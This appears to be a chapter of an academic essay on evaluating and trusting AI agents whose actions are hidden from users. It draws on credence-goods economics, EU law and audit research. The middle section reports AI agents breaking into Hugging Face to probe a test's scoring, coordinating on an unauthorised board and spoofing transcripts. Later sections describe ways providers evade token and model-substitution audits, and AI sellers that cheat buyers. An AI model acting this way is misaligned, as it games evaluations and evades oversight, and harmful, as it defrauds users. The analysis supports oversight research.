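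The approach rightly starts with who can judge a system and only then turns to how it scores, but its requirement that evaluators understand how the system works may be too strict. If Ortmann is right about AlphaFold2, careful testing can show that a system is reliable even if nobody fully understands it. A weaker condition would be that someone can tell how well the system performs by the standards that matter.

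When an AI agent's actions are hidden from its users, an evaluator needs both skill and records of what the agent did. People who have both often work for the provider, which may prefer them to keep quiet about what they find. Users therefore also need evaluators who are independent enough to publish unfavorable findings.

### Delegating trust to institutions

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose a framework called LoBOX, short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability". It distinguishes accidental opacity, which comes from avoidable causes such as poor documentation or secrecy, from opacity *per se*, which comes from the complexity of the model. The framework has three stages:

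1. *Reduce accidental opacity*, for example with clearer screens and documentation.
2. *Set limits on the opacity that remains.* Developers use tools that approximate the model's reasoning, and state the conditions under which people may use it.
3. *Delegate trust to institutions*, through outside audits, human oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions.

Complaints, audits or new evidence of harm can send a system back to an earlier stage. Developers get technical explanations, while patients or applicants get reasons in plain language and information on how to appeal.

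The first stage can lead to improvements. In one of the paper's illustrations, a welfare agency uses an algorithm that rejects applicants without telling them why. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons, cites the relevant rules and lets people challenge the result, although the algorithm remains just as complex.

Herrera and Calderón compare trust in AI with trust in vaccines, which people can have without knowing any biochemistry. They accept that this involves a "leap of faith" and want institutions to make it less dangerous. The comparison supports their argument about models whose workings are hidden. But researchers can observe what vaccines do, by counting how many vaccinated people fall ill and collecting doctors' reports of side effects. Oversight of vaccines works partly because it does not depend on the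 manufacturer to reveal what happened to patients.

The capacity approach focuses on whether anyone can evaluate a system, while LoBOX focuses more on the procedures around it. Each is incomplete without the other, since an appeals office can do little if its staff cannot judge the cases, and a capable auditor is little use to people who have nowhere to complain.

LoBOX's third stage is also less suited to hidden actions than to visible decisions. The welfare applicant has something to challenge because she knows that the agency has rejected her, but the subscription user does not know that her agent told a company she had been in hospital. Much of this opacity would count as accidental, because the provider could show her the message. For agents, the framework would therefore require better records and displays before anyone delegates trust to an institution. LoBOX is still a theoretical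 proposal, so we do not yet know how much trust its procedures would earn in practice, or how much they would deserve.

### What evaluators can see

An evaluator can examine a model before release, a sample of its finished work, a known incident, or a single user's task, and each provides different information.

| Kind of check | What the evaluator examines | What the user can learn | What stays open |
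|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The model's behaviour on chosen tasks | How often this version fails on such tasks | Whether it failed on her errand |
| Random audit | Logs and companies' records for a sample of real errands | How often the agent fails in ordinary use | Whether it failed on her errand, unless it was in the sample |
| Investigation of an incident | Records surrounding a known failure | How that failure came about | Failures that nobody has noticed |
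| Inspection of her errand | The agent's log and the records of the companies it dealt with | What the agent did for her | How it will behave next time |

A specialist who tests the model before release may see its full chain of thought and internal activity and still not know whether the gym closed the account. A receptionist at the gym could answer that in a minute without knowing anything about AI. For many questions about an agent's actions, a layperson with the right record knows more than an expert without it, so the comparison with experts and laypeople suits model opacity better than it suits hidden actions.

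Giving auditors access to records also reduces the user's privacy. The log of her errand may contain a year of her bank statements and parts of her correspondence. An auditor who reads it learns where she shops, whom she writes to and perhaps what illnesses she has. She might accept this to settle a dispute about £90, but she could reasonably refuse to let auditors inspect every errand. A random audit would need her consent or a reliable way to remove personal details, and removing them might make some mistakes harder to find.

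### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on the staff of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

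According to noze's summary of the investigators' findings, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 took part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The investigators concluded instead that the agents were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Their different conclusion is an example of what outsiders can add even when the company has all the records.

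noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, and concludes that a transcript is not evidence. That conclusion is too strong, because the investigators could evidently identify some of the false transcripts and learn a great deal from the rest. But an auditor who has nothing to compare the agent's own transcript with might not notice that it is false.

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* says that its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of the company's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

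Wijk and colleagues say the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal happened about a week before that period. When the report appeared on 26 August, OpenAI knew about the break-in but had not yet told the Australian agency. An investigation can be accurate about everything within its scope and still give readers too favourable an impression of the company.

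A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that carried *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter proposes giving a neutral party the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies do not agree to this voluntarily, the law could require it for severe enough incidents. The complaint about independence is fair, because a company that sets the scope can exclude embarrassing questions. But six days of limited access produced a better account of the attack than the public had before.

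According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. This would help researchers understand why agents misbehave, but it would probably not help the subscription user, because a false claim for a £40 refund is unlikely to be among the most serious incidents.

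### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some records and explanations. The law uses "trustworthy" without defining it, as Katja Langenbucher notes in the volume by Bücker and colleagues. In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission had announced an "ecosystem of trust" to give citizens the confidence to take up AI. That confidence benefits citizens only if the systems deserve it. Lucia Franke and Benjamin Müller argue in the same volume that the Act and the EU's ethics guidelines mostly treat trust as reliability and neglect the freedom of the person who is trusted.

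The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, they can assess the system themselves, without an outside auditor.

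These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation if an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Langenbucher suggests that counterfactual explanations could be useful for credit scoring, in line with a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been £2,000 lower. This would help her understand and contest the decision, but such an explanation would not show what an agent had written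 to a gym.

An agent that cancels subscriptions would probably not count as high-risk, so its user could not rely on these rules. Even if the rules applied, the duty to keep logs would not by itself give her the right to read them. A provider could also delete the logs after the minimum six months. If she asked the agent to cancel a yearly subscription in January and noticed in December that it had renewed, the log could already be gone.

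## When the user cannot check what was delivered

A company whose customers cannot check its work can save money by doing less of it. An agent that reads every bank statement and checks every confirmation page costs its provider more in computing than one that skims. If both send back the same paragraph, the user will pay the same for either. She still has reason to trust the provider if it would lose more by skimping than it would save. Economists have studied for half a century when that is likely.

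They distinguish two advantages a seller may have. With hidden information, the seller knows something the buyer does not, such as which repair a car needs. With hidden action, the seller does something the buyer cannot observe, such as fitting a used part. Hidden action is close to action opacity. Hidden information is narrower than model opacity because it requires the seller to know something, and perhaps nobody at the provider knows why the model picked the gym. A company cannot exploit a fact it does not have, but the provider does know which model it ran and for how long.

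### Car repairs

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, unlike clothes, which she can inspect before paying, or wine, which she can judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines such goods as those for which an expert knows more than the buyer about the quality she needs.

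A mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists three ways he can cheat. He can replace more parts than necessary (overtreatment), do too little so that the car still breaks down (undertreatment), or charge for a filter he never changed (overcharging). The paper cites an American estimate that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

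The car's owner does not know which repairs it needs, but she can at least tell whether it runs afterward. With other credence goods, such as organic food, the buyer cannot tell what she received. The subscription user has both problems, since she does not know how much work her statements need and may never learn whether the agent did it.

### A worked example

Suppose that solving a problem is worth 10 to the buyer. Half of all problems are big and need a service that costs the seller 6. The other half are small, and a service that costs 2 is enough. The expensive service solves both kinds of problem. If the seller always provides the service the buyer needs, their average joint gain is

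$$\tfrac12(10-6)+\tfrac12(10-2)=6$$

Now suppose that the buyer cannot see which service she got and has no claim against the seller if it fails. A seller who cares only about money will always provide the cheap service and charge the high price. Half the problems stay unsolved, and the joint gain falls to

$$\tfrac12(0-2)+\tfrac12(10-2)=3$$

The buyer can work this out too, so she will not pay much. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses these numbers for a market with four competing sellers, whole-number prices, and a buyer who keeps 1.6 if she walks away. At a price of 4, she would expect to gain only 5 − 4 = 1, so she would walk away. Competition therefore pushes the price down to 3.

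Either of two rules would restore honest service in theory. Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem, so he provides the expensive service for big problems and the cheap one for small problems, which saves him 4. He still charges the high price every time, but buyers expect this and treat it as a flat fee.

Under verifiability, the buyer can see which service she received, so the seller has to charge the price of that service. His honesty then depends on his mark-ups. If he charges 3 for the cheap service and 7 for the expensive one, he earns 1 on either and has no reason to provide the wrong one. If he charges 3 and 8, he earns more on the expensive service and will always provide it, and with prices of 3 and 6 he will always provide the cheap one. Buyers who understand this will choose sellers with equal mark-ups.

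| Rule | Prices charged | Problems solved | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | Half | 2 | 1 |
| Liability only | 5 | All | 5 | 1 |
| Verifiability only | 3 or 7 | All | 5 | 1 |

These results depend on strong assumptions: the seller's diagnosis is free and always right, buyers know his costs, and he is honest whenever cheating would gain him nothing. The results also assume that a seller under the liability rule cannot leave a problem unsolved. In reality, someone has to discover the failure and prove it.

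Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with 936 students who traded for real money over 16 rounds. In their basic version, each buyer met one seller, who could earn 1.6 by not trading. Without liability or verifiability, the theory predicts no trade in this version, but buyers and sellers traded 45% of the time. Sellers gave the cheap service for 53% of big problems, although 27% of sellers provided the right service in every round.

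Liability increased the gains the market achieved from 18% to 84% of what was possible. With verifiability alone, the market achieved 16%. Only about 4% of sellers' offers had the equal mark-ups that would have made the sellers honest, and the most common prices were 6 and 8, which reward undertreatment. If paid volunteers who had just passed a test on the rules did not arrive at the right prices, one should not expect an AI market to do so without help.

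### Which model answered?

An AI provider can cheat in the same ways as the mechanic. It can use a small model for a task that needs a large one, run a long calculation for a simple question, or charge for a model it did not use. Many businesses buy access to models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive text. They cannot prove from the text alone which model wrote it.

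*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect substitution. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed version, which stores the same parameters less precisely and is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name was also unreliable, because a hidden instruction could make it answer with the name of another company's model. A statistical comparison of outputs could sometimes detect a compressed large model, but it failed when the provider used the compressed version for only a fifth of requests. Providers could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

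A newer method does better. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that uses the auditor's own copy of the advertised model. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token of an answer, the copy calculates how surprising it is, s, how surprising the copy's own choices would be on average, H, and their variance, σ². The whole answer then gets the score

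$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An answer from the advertised model should score close to 0. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, but these differences tend to shift all the scores together. The audit corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If too many do, it flags the provider.

When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But when the substitute was the model's previous release, running with default settings on the developer's own platform, the audit never detected it at that rate of substitution. TokenRhythm created its own mixtures of genuine and substituted answers, so the results do not show how often providers cheat. Outsiders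 also cannot use the method on closed models, because they have no copy to compare. For such services, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for evidence in the reasoning summaries that users receive.

There is some evidence that unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the developers do not sell it. Researchers had used these services for 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services by comparing answers to selected questions with the known "fingerprints" of many models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the test. Two services that sold GPT-5 seemed to supply GLM-4-9B, a small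 open model, instead.

One service that sold GPT-5-mini seemed to supply the larger GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade. A fingerprint is also only probable evidence, since the method was right 96% of the time in a trial where the researchers knew the true model. The results cover three resellers and do not show that official providers substitute models.

One finding suggests that performance should concern buyers more than identity. The fingerprint test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, yet on a set of medical exam questions, the official version answered about 84% correctly and the resold versions about 37%. Checking only the model's identity would have missed this gap. Zhang and colleagues could not establish its cause.

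### Paying for hidden reasoning

Providers of commercial models often charge by the token, including the tokens in a model's chain of thought. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens, and quotes OpenAI's documentation that such tokens are not visible but "are billed as output tokens". The customer sees the number on her bill but cannot check it by counting the tokens, because the text is hidden from her.

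*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for raising the count of hidden tokens to increase the bill without necessarily improving the answer. In the simplest form, the provider reports a false count. The paper also warns of "call inflation" in services built on agents, whose many calls to models and tools are equally hard for a customer to check.

Auditors have tried to count tokens without publishing the reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check the number of tokens and whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. It detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases. *Token Inflation* (2026) later found that dishonest providers could evade this and other audits, and concluded that more transparency cannot guarantee accurate bills while the provider controls the evidence. These papers show how a provider could overcharge without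 being caught, but they are not evidence that any particular company does so.

Even if the token count were accurate, the provider would still have an incentive to overtreat. If it earns a margin on each token, it earns more from a long chain of thought than a short one, like the seller who charges 3 and 8. A flat monthly fee reverses the incentive, because each extra token costs the provider money and brings in nothing. The subscription user might get too much reasoning under one contract and too little under the other, and she could not easily tell from the summary whether either had happened.

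### AI as the seller

Erlei put the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the market from the worked example. When AI played both sides, every buyer in the simulated markets bought with liability and none bought without it. The AI sellers set their prices too high and mostly planned to cheat unless told to care about fairness or the joint gain. Some sellers given those instructions would have been honest, but the buyers could not see the instructions.

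In a second experiment, people bought from AI sellers that Erlei had told to maximise their own earnings. Without liability or verifiability, between 44% and 50% of buyers approached an AI seller, whereas 66% approached a human one. The AI always gave the cheap service at the high price, so their caution was justified. Under liability, about 78% bought from either kind of seller. The human sellers had been free to choose their aims, so the comparison is better evidence of what happens when an AI's owner wants it to be selfish than of how honest AI is. Owners might want a selfish AI because it earns more. Without either rule, a group of four human sellers earned 3.2 on average, while four AI sellers earned between 5.2 and 10 for the people they represented.

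Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its aim. Many chose to maximise the joint gain. When buyers could see the chosen aim, they favoured these sellers, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. When the aim was hidden, the improvement disappeared.

This result is encouraging for disclosure, but buyers in the experiment could rely on what they saw. Users cannot check a real provider's claim that "our agent puts you first", because it is a claim about how the agent was trained. The experiments also used a single round and a model that is now old. Newer models might price more sensibly or cheat more cleverly.

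### Making the provider pay

In the worked example, a seller who gives the cheap service for a big problem saves 4. Suppose that he has to pay a penalty L whenever a buyer notices such a failure. If d is the detection rate, as before, cheating no longer pays when

$$d\times L\geq 4$$

If buyers notice every failure, a penalty of 4 is enough to keep the seller honest. If they notice one in ten, the penalty has to be 40, four times what solving the problem was worth. A money-back guarantee at the flat price of 5 is a weak penalty, because it keeps the seller honest only if buyers notice at least 80% of failures.

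Liability for what an agent does also has to cover failures that nobody intended. The provider may have wanted the gym membership cancelled as much as the user did. Liability would give the provider a reason to test the agent more thoroughly and to have it check confirmation pages. But someone must decide whether the fault lay with the provider, the company that trained the model, the gym, or a user who never explained what she meant by "unused".

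A provider that must pay for every failure its records reveal also has a reason to keep poor records. One answer is to count missing evidence against whoever could have kept it. Cofone and Strandburg propose something similar for algorithmic decisions in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. If errors fall mostly on one side, or outcomes differ strongly between social groups, they argue that the law should presume in favour of more disclosure and the organisation should have to justify its secrecy.

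Insurance would get the user her money back without a dispute over fault. An insurer sees claims from many users and loses money if it misjudges an agent, but a low premium would still be misleading here, because nobody claims for a failure they have not noticed. With the two invented agents compared earlier, users would claim on 4% of A's errands and 2% of B's, although B fails four times as often. An insurer that based premiums on claims would therefore charge half as much for B. It would have to inspect errands at random to avoid this. Insurance that covers the provider's own losses can also make the provider less careful, which is another case of hidden action.

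### Proving what ran

A provider can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it calculated an answer with a particular model, while keeping the model's parameters secret. Users then do not have to take the provider's word for which model ran. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still require a great deal of extra computing for large models.

They consider secure hardware more practical. Part of the processor is sealed off so that even the provider cannot alter the program inside, and the chip issues a signed statement of what it is running. In their test with a small model, this reduced tokens per second by about 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. She also needs a published fingerprint of the genuine model to compare with the statement, and the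 provider has to agree to the arrangement.

A proof of this kind would show whether the provider had substituted a cheaper model. If the sealed program also counted tokens, the proof could show whether the number on the bill was correct. It would not show that the task needed that many tokens, or that the agent told the truth to the gym. In the terms of the worked example, it provides verifiability but not liability, and verifiability alone did little to help the students in the laboratory. It would be most useful to a business that has already tested a model carefully and wants to be sure of getting the same one every day.

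### Would reputation be enough?

One objection is that a well-known company would be foolish to cheat, since it would lose far more in future business than it saved. The formula for penalties gives this some support, because if L is the value of all that business, cheating may be unprofitable even when d is tiny. This reason for trust applies more to a large provider than to an anonymous reseller. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities, and four had closed by the time the paper was written.

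But L is large only if one discovery drives away many customers, and a single false refund claim probably would not. A provider can also do poor work without any plan that a whistleblower could expose, by never looking for failures that users don't complain about.

The experimental evidence is mixed. When the students could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, sellers overcharged less often, but reputation did not make the market significantly more efficient. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often left big problems unsolved. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved how experts treated their customers. Buyers in the laboratory also learned after every round how much they had gained, so they knew when a seller had left their problem unsolved, but the subscription user often gets no such feedback.

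Even people who know that a system has decided against them may do little about it. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 patients who were denied cover appealed, but about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. That rate may overstate the share of all denials that were wrong, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But with so few appeals, even a high error rate might do little harm to a company's reputation.
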